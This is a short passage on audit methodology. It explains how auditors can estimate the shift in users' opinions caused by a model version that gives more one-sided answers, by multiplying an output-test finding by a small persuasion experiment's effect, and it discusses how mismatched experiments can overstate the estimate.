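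Auditors can still estimate the effect on users by combining an output test with a small experiment. Suppose a test of 9,800 answers from each version finds a two-point rise in one-sided answers, and a separate experiment with 1,030 people per group finds that a one-sided answer moves opinion by four points. Multiplying the two gives an estimated shift of 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.14. The experiment needs about 2,000 people instead of more than a million.

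The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the experiment matches real use of the product. If the auditor's participants read more carefully than ordinary users, or if the one-sided answers in the experiment are more blatant than the real ones, the estimate will be too high. The auditor can reduce that risk by showing participants actual answers from the output test, chosen at random from those the judges scored as one-sided.
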